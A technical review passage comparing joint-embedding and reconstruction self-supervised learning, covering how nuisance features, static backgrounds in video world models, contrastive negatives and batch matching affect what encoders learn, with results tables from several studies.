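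Suppose the signal has variance 4, and ordinary augmentation adds 1 to that variance but doesn't change the nuisance. The table shows how large $\alpha$ must be before each method drops the nuisance.

| Variance of the nuisance | Joint embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.5 | any value, including 0 |
| 4 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 8 | above 0.5 | above 1.2 |
| 40 | above 0.5 | above 3.4 |

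Reconstruction discards a weak nuisance even if augmentation never changes it, whereas joint embedding keeps it because any component that augmentation leaves unchanged gets the highest possible score of 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem would likewise count such a component as content. Joint embedding has the advantage when the nuisance is strong. In this example, the two methods are equal when the nuisance and the signal have the same variance, and the paper's Corollary 4.5 generalises this threshold.

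More data does not remove the requirement on $\alpha$ for either family. For supervised learning, however, Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear model with enough labelled images learns to ignore the nuisance whatever the augmentation, because each label appears with many values of the nuisance. The proof assumes that nuisance and signal are independent, so it does not apply to backgrounds that predict the class, as in Waterbirds.

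Van Assel and colleagues' model also simplifies masked autoencoders (MAE). Its reconstruction loss covers the whole input, whereas MAE's covers only the hidden patches. Masking removes the reward for encoding independent pixel noise, but that noise still counts in their model's loss. The difference matters less for nuisances common to all patches.

### Tests on corrupted images

Van Assel and colleagues first tested the theory with linear models on handwritten digits, clothing images and single-cell gene-expression data, all with added artificial nuisance components. Reconstruction worked well under any augmentation when the nuisance components were weak, but failed when they were strong, even with large samples. Joint embedding needed augmentations that were somewhat aligned with the nuisance components, but the strength of those components hardly affected its performance.

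They then trained deep networks on ImageNet photographs with a fixed corruption in each image, at severities from 1 to 5. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent.

| Corruption and severity | BYOL | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation, 1 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 64.9 |
| Pixelation, 5 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 46.8 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 61.6 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 44.8 |
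| Zoom blur, 1 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 64.1 |
| Zoom blur, 5 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 51.3 |

MAE lost 25% of its accuracy on average between the lowest and the highest severity, against 12% for BYOL and 11% for DINO. This agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the loss. Each method used its standard augmentations, which include blurring and colour changes for BYOL and DINO but are usually cropping and flipping for MAE. According to the theory, augmentations that resemble the corruption should help by themselves. Pixelation and blur also destroy parts of the object, a case the theory excludes. Unlike the nuisance factors in ColoredMNIST, the corruptions do not predict the class or change between training and test.

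A second set of experiments varied the augmentation but not the method. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog of severity 4, adding some fog to SimCLR's augmentations raised accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%. Across 16 corruptions at five severities, adding the matching corruption helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. It did not help with brightness changes or with spatter, which covers parts of the object. BYOL and VICReg, both joint-embedding methods without negatives, improved in 60% and 85% of the cases tested, respectively. The experiments did not test MAE this way, so the evidence for the prediction that reconstruction needs closer alignment under a strong nuisance comes from the linear experiments.

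Van Assel and colleagues advise using reconstruction when the irrelevant components have low variance and little is known about suitable augmentations. They recommend joint embedding when the irrelevant components have high variance or when good augmentations are available. They expect the irrelevant components of real data to usually have high variance, and give image backgrounds and laboratory batch effects as examples. This advice is difficult to apply because it requires knowing which components are irrelevant, and how much they vary, before choosing the method.

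### The choice of mask can reverse the ranking

The variance of the irrelevant components does not alone determine whether a model encodes them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, compared two prediction targets using the same ImageNet-100 photographs, encoder and masks. One model predicted the hidden pixels. The other followed I-JEPA and predicted the representation of the hidden regions, as computed by a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs.

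| Shape of the hidden region | Pixel target | Representation target |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly scattered patches | 55.1 | 40.8 |
| Horizontal strips, one patch high | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| Four blocks | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Two blocks | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| One block | 58.3 | 62.9 |

Predicting representations was better by 4 to 6 points when the mask hid one, two or four large blocks, and worse by 10 to 14 points when it hid scattered patches, strips or small blocks. Every row used the same photographs, so the variance of their backgrounds was also the same. These results qualify Van Assel and colleagues' advice but do not contradict their theory, in which both the augmentation and the variance matter. The two models used different optimiser settings, so small differences between the columns mean little.

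Xie and Alanwar attribute the reversal to how easily a model can fill the gaps. It can interpolate a thin strip from the visible neighbours, but not the structures inside a large block. A pixel target stays the same even if the encoder relies on interpolation. A representation target, however, comes from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. If the encoder captures mainly simple local properties, the copy does too, and the target becomes easy to predict.

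They tested this by replacing the moving target with the output of a fixed network that already represented image content. The gap between scattered patches and blocks shrank from 19 points to 1.5. Predicting representations instead of pixels therefore does not by itself prevent an encoder from relying on low-level properties. When the encoder helps produce the target, the mask has to make the target hard to predict from those properties alone.

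## Why do models that predict future frames encode static backgrounds?

Like I-JEPA, a video model can predict the representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. Engineers build such models to learn how things move, often for robot planning. But the parts of a clip that stay still are the easiest to predict, and in several experiments the models encoded the background and did not encode the moving objects.

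### Two requirements that a background meets

Let $o_t$ be frame $t$ of a clip and $a_t$ the action, such as a motor command, between that frame and the next. An encoder turns each frame into a representation $z_t$, and a predictor $p$ estimates the next one. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,R(z)$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second term, $\lambda R$, prevents representation collapse by keeping the representations varied. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) introduced LeWM, in which $R$ pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution. VICReg requires each output to vary and to be uncorrelated with the others. Contrastive versions use negatives from other clips instead.

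Suppose each clip has its own unchanging background. If the encoder outputs only the background, then $z_{t+1}=z_t$, and a predictor that copies its input makes no error. Backgrounds differ between clips, so the representations also vary. The encoder satisfies both loss terms perfectly without recording any movement. A robot could not plan with it, because every action would lead to the same predicted representation.

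Slow features are properties that change little over time. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* aims to learn them because the objects in a scene or the plot of a book last longer than noise. The approach fails when the slowest feature in the data is irrelevant.

### The moving-dot experiment

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, demonstrated the problem with clips of a single dot moving around a unit square in steps specified by the actions. Each clip has 17 frames of 28 × 28 pixels. They placed either random pixel noise or CIFAR-10 pictures behind the dot, and this background either stayed fixed for the whole clip or changed in every frame. They trained the models on a million clips, then tested whether a linear probe could recover the dot's position from the predicted representations.

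All the methods worked without noise and with noise that changed in every frame. When the changing noise was made stronger, reconstruction needed new settings, but the joint-embedding methods, VICReg and SimCLR, did not. With fixed noise, both joint-embedding methods failed, even after a search over 100 settings for each condition. Reconstruction still worked as long as the brightest noise pixel was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

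This result reverses the usual ranking under a strong nuisance, but it agrees with Van Assel and colleagues' model, in which joint embedding keeps any component that is the same in both views. Here the two views are successive frames, which share a fixed background. A reconstruction model also encodes the background, but its loss increases for every frame in which it draws the dot in the wrong place. Later work still finds an advantage in predicting representations when the noise changes. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), plans based on predicted representations were more robust to unpredictable noise than plans based on predicted observations, most clearly on tasks that required 25 steps.

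A second experiment had three dots, each in its own colour channel: one that followed the actions, one that moved at random, and one that stayed still during each clip. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error as a fraction of the square's side.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
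| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Trained on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The controlled dot is harder to locate from VICReg's representation than from an untrained network's. The random dot has a high error in every row because the model processes only the first frame and must predict the rest. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder so that the action can be recovered from its output, shows the opposite pattern to VICReg. It retains the controlled dot's position and loses the stationary dot's.

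### Negatives from the same clip

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, traced the failure of the contrastive methods to the choice of negatives. They compared two quite different models that both use InfoNCE with negatives from other clips. Sobal and colleagues' SimCLR model has 512 outputs and receives the actions. DySIB receives no actions and compresses pairs of frames into a few numbers, and they trained it on 1,000 real videos of a swinging pendulum. With fixed noise, the probe's error in both models rose towards the level of random guessing as the noise grew stronger.

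Their remedy changes only the set of negatives. For frame $t$ of clip $n$, the two choices are

$$\text{other clips: }\{z_t^{(m)}:m\neq n\}\qquad\text{same clip: }\{z_{t'}^{(n)}:t'\neq t\}$$

If the negatives come from other clips, an encoder that outputs only the background has a loss close to zero at a low temperature, because the negatives' backgrounds differ from the anchor's. If the negatives are the other 16 frames of a 17-frame clip, they have the same representation as the positive, so the encoder does no better than chance and its loss is $\ln 17\approx2.83$. Only features that change during the clip can reduce this loss.

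With negatives from the same video, the error under fixed noise stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the dot's position or the pendulum's angle, at every noise strength tested. In a version of DySIB with only two outputs, the representations of the pendulum formed a ring ordered by angle when there was no noise. Fixed noise broke the ring into a separate cluster for each video when the negatives came from other videos, but using negatives from the same video restored the ring.

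The remedy works least well when the background changes at an intermediate speed. In the dot experiment, the error peaked when the noise persisted for about 17 frames, the length of a clip. Such noise is stable enough to help with prediction but varies enough for the model to tell frames apart by it. The peak was small for noise up to about twice the dot's brightness and larger for stronger noise. Longer clips lowered the peak, but with negatives from other clips, the worst error stayed close to that of random guessing at every clip length.

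For each condition in the dot experiment, Gulati and Nemenman report the setting with the lowest probe error out of 50. Choosing this way requires labels, so the errors with same-clip negatives may be lower than someone without labels would get. The failure with other-clip negatives is more convincing, because even the best of the 50 settings failed.

Earlier experiments on speech suggested the same effect. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* trained models with different negatives and tested how well a linear classifier could recognise 41 speech sounds from their representations. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came only from other recordings by various speakers, and 65.2% when they came only from the same recording. A speaker's voice is constant within a recording, so the model can use it as a shortcut in the first case but not in the second. Negatives from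 other recordings by the same speaker gave 64.6%, which suggests that the voice caused most of the difference.

### What the H-JEPA appendix proves

Many newer video models use no negatives, so this remedy does not apply to them directly. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem when they trained such a model on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene, lighting and objects differ from clip to clip. They analyse the failure in an appendix to *H-JEPA*.

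It divides the content of a clip into a background that stays constant, a foreground that the actions influence, and distractors that move independently of the actions. An encoder is *slow-feature collapsed* if its output depends only on the background, and is therefore constant within every clip. The degree of collapse is

$$\chi=\frac{\text{average variance of }z_t\text{ within a clip}}{\text{total variance of }z_t}$$

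which is 0 for complete collapse.

Sobal and colleagues gave one example of a collapsed encoder, which copies Gaussian noise and has zero VICReg loss. Zhang, Terver and colleagues prove that collapse can reach the minimum loss with any term $R$ that depends only on the overall distribution of single representations. If backgrounds vary continuously, one function can map them to numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a second can map those numbers to vectors with whatever distribution $R$ requires. The predictor again copies its input. Changing the required variance, correlations or shape of the distribution therefore cannot rule out collapse, so the loss has to compare representations from different times.

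A second theorem gives a lower bound on the prediction error:

$$\min_p\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}(z_{t+1}\mid\text{full state at }t,\;a_t)$$

The right-hand side is the variance that remains in the next representation when the present state and the action are fully known. It is zero for an encoder that records only a static background, but above zero for one that records, for example, how an object slips in a robot's grip, if the slipping is partly random. The prediction loss therefore favours encoding the background over anything partly unpredictable.

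However, the bound is also zero for a movement that follows exactly from the action, and the theorem does not determine which of two zero-loss encoders training will find. Zhang, Terver and colleagues write that the errors in the three-dot experiment follow their bound. But the controlled dot moved exactly as its actions specified, so its bound is zero, like the stationary dot's, and yet VICReg located it no better than the random one. The cause must lie in how training reaches one good solution rather than another. Copying a background may be easier to learn than locating a dot and adding its movement, which would be another case of the simplicity bias in contrastive learning.

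The proof also explains why many simulated tasks do not have this problem. If all clips have the same background, encoding it cannot make the representations vary, so the encoder has to use something else. Differences between clips accounted for 75% of the variance in the representations on DROID, compared with 28% on Cube, a simulated task with a fixed camera.

### Making the encoder reveal the action

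Zhang, Terver and colleagues' remedy is an inverse-dynamics loss. A small network $h$, discarded after training, estimates the action from two successive representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2$$

If the encoder outputs only the background, $h$ receives the same vector twice and can at best predict the average action for that background. If actions are scaled to variance 1 and unrelated to the scene, the error per action dimension is at least 1. With the weight of 50 that the paper uses in one comparison, this collapse adds at least 50 to the loss.

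Each plan's score measures how closely the robot arm's path follows a human expert's. The expert's path scores 100% and an arm that does not move scores 0%. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, the longest-lasting set of runs reached 8% at best and ended at −81%, with $\chi$ close to 0.01. With the loss, the score was 31% at the end of training. Rewarding the encoder for any change between frames, which needs no record of the actions, kept the predictor from merely copying its input, but the plans were not clearly better than leaving the arm still. All scores come from comparing plans with 16 recorded clips, not from moving a robot.

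A static background can also be harmful when little of the picture moves. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a small disc has to reach a zone or push one of several small objects into it. LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, although it solves 98% of trials on PushT, a similar task with one large block. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised success from 0.3% to 34.8%.

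In their control experiments, the extra network and loss term helped only when the encoder learned from the correct actions. The full method, which applies the loss to the outputs of both the encoder and the predictor, reached a success rate of 36.8% in one set of runs. Applying the loss to the encoder alone gave 29.0%, and to the predictor alone 1.0%. Shuffling the actions so that they no longer matched the frames gave 0.3%.

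### What each remedy leaves out

An inverse dynamics objective rewards the encoder only for information that helps predict the action. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) use this objective as the only protection against collapse, and intend it to make the encoder discard whatever the agent cannot control. In their simple scenes of moving dots, the number of directions in which the representations varied matched the number of controllable quantities. But an agent may need to know about things it cannot control.

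*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with the video game Pong, in which the agent moves two bats to hit a ball while a scoreboard changes slowly. The table shows the error of a powerful nonlinear probe, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
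| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, best settings found | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics alone | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

On Pong with default settings, LeWM encoded only the score. Inverse dynamics encoded only the bats, so it missed the ball they must hit. Better settings fixed LeWM's encoding of Pong but hardly helped in two more complex games. In one of them, a golf game, inverse dynamics encoded the player's ball but not the moving obstacles.

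MotionJEPA adds a task that does not require action labels. It predicts an encoding of the difference between two successive frames from their representations. This trains the encoder to record anything that moves, while a Gaussian penalty like LeWM's preserves static features. In four control tasks with a wood-grain background that differed between clips, LeWM succeeded 20.4% of the time, inverse dynamics 77.2%, MotionJEPA 81.8% and the two combined 86.4%. Removing the Gaussian penalty on the frame representations reduced MotionJEPA's success rate to 65.4%, so some of the slowly changing information was useful. The method presumably also encodes irrelevant things that move, such as leaves in the wind.

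Negatives from the same clip give the encoder no reason to encode anything that stays constant within a clip. In a pendulum video, that includes the pendulum's length as well as dust on the lens. A driving model could fail to encode that the road is wet. The negatives must also vary enough, because a clip in which little happens offers few useful comparisons. If a clip covers several swings of a pendulum, some negatives show the same position as the positive, and training pushes the representations of identical states apart. Gulati and Nemenman suggest mixing negatives from the same clip with negatives from other clips, but did not test this.

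How much information inverse dynamics discards depends on the other terms in the loss. In the Pong and three-dot experiments, it was the only term that prevented collapse. When Strohm and colleagues combined it with LeWM's Gaussian penalty, a probe could locate both the disc and the pushed objects, even though the action does not determine where the objects are. On DROID, the representations collapsed without the Gaussian penalty at every weight of the inverse-dynamics loss. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the representation into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports that this was more robust to visual distractors than inverse dynamics alone.

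Most of these experiments train and test on backgrounds of the same kind, so they measure what content the representations lose more than how well they generalise out of distribution. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) changes the background only at test time. Its baseline, which predicts the representations of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, then planned much worse in a maze, although the maze's dynamics were unchanged. The paper adds a second encoder that places two states close together if similar states follow them. This encoder discards details, static or moving, that do not affect what happens next, so it would also discard a sign that tells the robot which exit to take.

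## Can one causal account cover both contrastive and reconstruction-based learning?

A contrastive encoder tends to keep a nuisance factor that helps distinguish images, while a masked autoencoder tends to keep one that explains much of the pixel variance. Qiang and colleagues propose a single causal explanation for both tendencies and use it to derive a remedy that changes only which images share a training batch. The explanation fits contrastive learning fairly well but has serious gaps when applied to masked reconstruction.

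In the model, the anchor $x^{\text{anchor}}$ is the target, $x^+$ is an altered or partly hidden copy of it, and the unobserved variable $s$ represents attributes such as colour, style or background.

### Each pair as a class, each batch as a task

In a contrastive batch of 256 images, the model has to match $x^+$ to the correct one of 256 anchors. This is a classification task with 256 classes and one example of each. The next batch contains other images, so it is a different task. Qiang and colleagues therefore describe SSL as training on a long series of small classification tasks. They regard a later use of the encoder, such as telling bird species apart, as another task of the same general kind, and offer this as a reason SSL often works well on unfamiliar data.

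In masked reconstruction, the anchor is the original image. If we read the model's prediction $\hat{x}$ as the centre of a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$-\ln p(x^{\text{anchor}}\mid x^+)=\frac{\lVert\hat{x}-x^{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

Lowering the squared error therefore raises the probability of the anchor. In this sense, contrastive and reconstruction-based methods both maximise $p(x^{\text{anchor}}\mid x^+)$, and the rest of the theory uses only this quantity.

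Earlier causal accounts were narrower. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* focuses on contrastive learning and adds a penalty that keeps a model's predictions the same across augmentations. *On the Generalization and Causal Explanation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Song and colleagues, 2024) covers only methods that match views, and uses causal analysis to explain how to undo overfitting in an encoder's last layers.

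The idea that batches are tasks can't fully explain why SSL transfers well. SimCLR solved the same kind of 'which anchor?' task with and without colour distortion, but its representations were much better with the distortion. *ArCL Enhancing Contrastive Learning with Augmentation-Robust Representations* (2023) emphasises augmentation instead, and proves that contrastive learning does well on later tasks whose data resemble the augmented training data.

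### How much weight the nuisance gets

Proposition 3.1 states that an SSL model will use $s$ to measure similarity or to reconstruct. To prove this, Qiang and colleagues reduce each task to deciding whether $x^+$ belongs to a given anchor. Let $y=1$ if it does and $y=-1$ if it does not, with equal probability. The model's content evidence depends on $y$. Its nuisance evidence, such as whether the colours look alike, depends on a second sign $n$, which agrees with $y$ with probability $p$. Both kinds of evidence are Gaussian, and they are independent given $y$.

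These assumptions give an exact answer. Let $2a$ be the log-likelihood ratio of the content evidence, that is, the logarithm of how much more probable this evidence is if $y=1$ than if $y=-1$. Let $2b$ be the log-likelihood ratio of the nuisance evidence for $n=1$ against $n=-1$. The model cannot observe $n$, so it has to average over both values. The probability of the nuisance evidence is then proportional to $pe^b+(1-p)e^{-b}$ if the pair matches and to $(1-p)e^b+pe^{-b}$ if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a match are

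$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=-1)}=2a+\ln\frac{p\,e^{b}+(1-p)\,e^{-b}}{(1-p)\,e^{b}+p\,e^{-b}}$$

The table shows the resulting probability of a match when the content evidence is weakly in favour, with $a=0.5$.

| Agreement rate $p$ | Colours look alike ($b=2$) | Colours look different ($b=-2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With $p=0.9$, the model classifies the pair as a non-match when the colours differ, even though the content indicates a match. With $p=0.5$, colour carries no information about $y$ and the second term is zero. Colour distortion moves $p$ towards 0.5 because it makes two views of the same photograph agree in colour less often.

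The formula also limits the effect of colour, because the second term cannot exceed $\ln(p/(1-p))$ however large $b$ is. For $p=0.9$, this limit is 2.2. Content evidence has no such limit. If $a=3$, the probability of a match is at least 0.98 whether or not the colours suggest a match. An encoder that extracts strong evidence about the object would therefore still use colour, but colour would rarely change its answer.

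The proof in the paper's appendix replaces the exact formula with two special cases, $2a$ for pairs that are easy to distinguish and $2a+2b$ for pairs that are as hard as possible. The nuisance has zero weight in the easy case, which contradicts the unconditional wording of Proposition 3.1. In the exact formula, the two cases correspond to $p=0.5$ and $p=1$, and the difficulty of the pairs has no separate effect. The proof also inverts a ratio, so that, as printed, stronger evidence for a match lowers the probability of one.

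The proposition is therefore true if corrected to say that the best possible model uses the nuisance whenever $p$ differs from 0.5. This result applies to an ideal classifier with two clues, and it does not show how strongly a trained network relies on $s$.

### Making the nuisance independent of the anchor

Qiang and colleagues next consider every environment $e$ in which images form in the same way:

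$$p^e(x^+,x^{\text{anchor}},s)=p(x^+\mid x^{\text{anchor}},s)\;p^e(x^{\text{anchor}})\;p^e(s\mid x^{\text{anchor}})$$

The first factor is the same in all environments, while the other two can vary. In a post-intervention distribution (PID), $s$ is independent of the anchor, so $p(s)$ replaces $p^e(s\mid x^{\text{anchor}})$. The name comes from causal inference, where an intervention sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. In the two-clue example, a PID has $p=0.5$.

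According to Theorem 3.4, a model trained under a PID has the lowest worst-case loss over all environments. To illustrate this with the two-clue example, suppose that $a$ is always 0.5 or −0.5 and $b$ is always 2 or −2. The content evidence then favours the correct answer 73% of the time. The table gives the average loss, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

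| Model | Tested at $p=0.9$ | Tested at $p=0.5$ | Tested at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at $p=0.9$ | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| Trained at $p=0.5$ (PID) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model that uses colour is much better in its own environment and far worse than guessing when colour reverses. The PID model is less accurate in the first environment, but its loss is the same in every environment.

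The general proof has two steps. First, with $m$ equally likely anchors, the loss of the PID model in any environment is

$$\ln m-\mathbb{E}_e\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x^+\mid x^{\text{anchor}},s)\,\big\Vert\,p^{\text{PID}}(x^+\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\ln m$ is the loss from random guessing, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. The PID model therefore never does worse than guessing. Second, if $s$ depends on the anchor in one environment, the model that is best in that environment does worse than guessing in some other environment. The PID model therefore has a better worst case than any such model.

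The second step is an assumption about the world. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) proves the same theorem for training with labels and includes this assumption in the theorem statement. Qiang and colleagues introduce it only in the proof and discussion.

Whether a PID is the best choice depends on how far the correlation can weaken in other environments. In the two-clue example, if $p$ never falls below 0.74, the model trained at $p=0.9$ has a lower loss than the PID model in every environment. Similarly, if cows stand on grass in at least 80% of the photographs from every country where people will use a classifier, it is sensible for the classifier to rely partly on grass. A PID is the best choice for somebody who expects the correlation to vanish or reverse.

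The first step also requires that, under a PID, $s$ provide no further information about the anchor once $x^+$ is known. This assumption can fail for real images. A grey patch may be a white wall in shadow or a grey wall in sunlight, and knowing the lighting would help to tell which.

### Building the batches

Ordinary training data do not follow a PID, so Qiang and colleagues try to select batches that do. Their method has a modelling stage and a matching stage.

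In the modelling stage, they train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that describes data through unobserved variables. Its encoder estimates $s$ from a pair, and its decoder rebuilds $x^+$ from $s$ and the anchor. The VAE also learns how probable each value of $s$ is for a given anchor. They model this distribution as a member of the exponential family whose parameters can vary from batch to batch.

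For the matching stage, they borrow the propensity score from medical statistics. There it is the probability that a patient with certain characteristics receives a treatment, and researchers compare treated and untreated patients with equal scores. In the SSL version, the score of a pair is a list with one entry for every anchor $j$ in the dataset:

$$p(x_j^{\text{anchor}}\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid x_j^{\text{anchor}})}{\sum_i p(s\mid x_i^{\text{anchor}})}$$

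Suppose a dataset has only three images, two of red buses and one of a green field, and $s$ is either red or green. The probability that $s$ is red is 0.8 for each bus and 0.1 for the field. Every pair with $s$ = red then has the score (0.47, 0.47, 0.06), and every pair with $s$ = green has the score (0.15, 0.15, 0.69).

To build a batch, the method draws one pair at random and adds the pairs whose scores are closest to that pair's score. If the first image is a sketch, and $s$ represents style, the batch fills up with sketches. The method doesn't change the SSL loss, the augmentations or the network.

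There is good reason to expect this to work for contrastive learning if $s$ captures the nuisance. When all the images in a batch are sketches, for example, style can't distinguish the positive from the negatives. Gulati and Nemenman's use of negatives from the same video clip relies on the same principle. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 describes the extreme case, in which an encoder loses any feature that is constant within every batch. The method would therefore also discard a useful attribute if the VAE placed it in $s$.

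Comparing one list with all the others takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the dataset's size, and this happens for every batch. For ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the square is about 1.7 trillion. An approximate search would presumably take less computation.

### What changes when every image is its own class

Theorem 4.7 states that perfectly matched batches follow a PID. Its proof, however, ends with

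$$\hat{p}(x^{\text{anchor}}\mid s)=p(x^{\text{anchor}}\mid s)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the distribution after matching and $p$ is the original one. This equation says that matching has left the link between the anchor and $s$ unchanged. For a PID, the right-hand side would have to be $p(x^{\text{anchor}})$, which does not depend on $s$.

The supervised method that Wang and colleagues developed does break the link. For each training image, it picks $a$ other labels at random and, for each of them, finds an image with the same score. (This $a$ counts images and has nothing to do with the content evidence.) With $m$ labels and perfect matches, the result is

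$$\hat{p}(\text{label}\mid s)=\frac{1}{a+1}\left(\frac{a}{m-1}+\frac{m-a-1}{m-1}\,p(\text{label}\mid s)\right)$$

Suppose there are ten digits and 80% of red images show a 3. Matching each image with one other lowers this share to 41%. Four matches per image lower it to 18%, and nine lower it to 10%, at which point knowing that an image is red no longer helps predict its digit.

This works because a dataset contains thousands of images of each digit, in various colours. A red 3 can be matched with a red 7 even if most sevens are green. But when every image is its own class, each class has only one original photograph, with one background. If an elephant was photographed on grass, the dataset has no copy of that photograph with sand behind the elephant. So the method has to choose other anchors whose backgrounds are already similar, rather than choosing them at random and then looking for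 versions with the right background.

Another appendix gives a more convincing argument for Theorem 4.7. If all the pairs in a batch have the same score, then $s$ cannot help tell them apart, so $s$ is independent of the anchor within that batch. This is enough for a loss that compares images only within a batch. But across all of training, each anchor still appears with its own background, so the combined data do not follow a PID.

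The VAE may also fail to find the nuisance. In the supervised method, the decoder receives a label such as '3', which leaves out the colour, so the unobserved variable has to supply it. In the SSL version, the decoder receives the anchor, which usually shows the same scene as $x^+$, so the unobserved variable only needs to supply the differences between the two views, such as the position of the crop or a change of colour. Encoding the background that both views share would not clearly improve the training objective.

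Qiang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that the VAE's parameters are unique up to a linear transformation, but they acknowledge that they have not proved that the model identifies the spurious variable. Identifying it depends on their assumption about the form of $p(s\mid x^{\text{anchor}})$, which they call strong and leave for future research.

### Where masked reconstruction does not fit

The model requires an invertible function that produces $x^+$ from the anchor and $s$, so that $x^+$ determines both apart from noise. Masked reconstruction violates this requirement because a masked image does not determine the original; if it did, reconstruction would be trivial. Tight crops cause the same problem in contrastive learning, but MAE hides three quarters of every image by design.

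The meaning of $s$ is also unclear. The masked copy depends only on the original image and which patches are hidden, and MAE chooses those patches at random. Taken literally, then, $s$ is the mask, which is already independent of the anchor, so MAE already trains under a PID. The background that Qiang and colleagues want to neutralise is part of the anchor, so the model has to reproduce it to lower its loss.

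They partly concede this. They write that reconstruction "inherently requires encoding background semantics", and that the usual causal argument, that independence removes the background's influence, is therefore wrong for reconstruction-based methods. They rely on Theorem 3.4 instead, but its proof compares the model with a random guess among $m$ anchors, whereas MAE predicts continuous pixel values rather than choosing among anchors.

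The remedy also lacks an obvious mechanism in MAE. In contrastive learning, the model must tell each image apart from the others in its batch, so changing the batch changes the task. MAE's loss averages errors computed separately for each image, so regrouping the images would not change the total loss or the encoder that minimises it, provided every image still appeared equally often. Matching could still affect MAE indirectly, but not by making the background independent of the image. Images with many close matches enter more batches and gain weight, and batches of similar images change the path that training takes.

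The two families also behave differently on the same data, which a shared objective cannot explain by itself. In Van Assel and colleagues' linear model, each family can drop a nuisance that the other keeps. *Understanding the Robustness of Distributed Self-Supervised Learning Frameworks Against Non-IID Data* analyses training on data spread unevenly over many devices, and concludes that masked image modelling is inherently more robust to this unevenness than contrastive learning. A theory that predicts such results has to include how each loss weighs the nuisance, which $p(x^{\text{anchor}}\mid x^+)$ alone leaves out.

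### Tests with a changed nuisance factor

Qiang and colleagues tested matched batches on several datasets in which the nuisance changes between training and test. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test | SimCLR | SimCLR, matched batches | MAE | MAE, matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2 | 78.0 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
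| ColoredMNIST, reversed colours | 12.7 | 23.5 | 15.1 | 24.9 |
| PACS, paintings (unseen style) | 74.3 | 79.2 | – | – |

BYOL's accuracy on the unseen PACS style rose from 64.5% to 70.8%. On OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, SimCLR's accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of training and test style, by 2.9 points on average.

The Waterbirds gains are larger in the worst group than on average, as one would expect if the encoders relied less on the background. But the final worst-group accuracy of 24.9% is well below the 50% that guessing would give. Rammohan and colleagues' probes on DINOv2 encoders all scored above 70% in the worst group. Those encoders had far more training data and the protocols may differ, but matched batches clearly did not bring SimCLR or MAE near that level.

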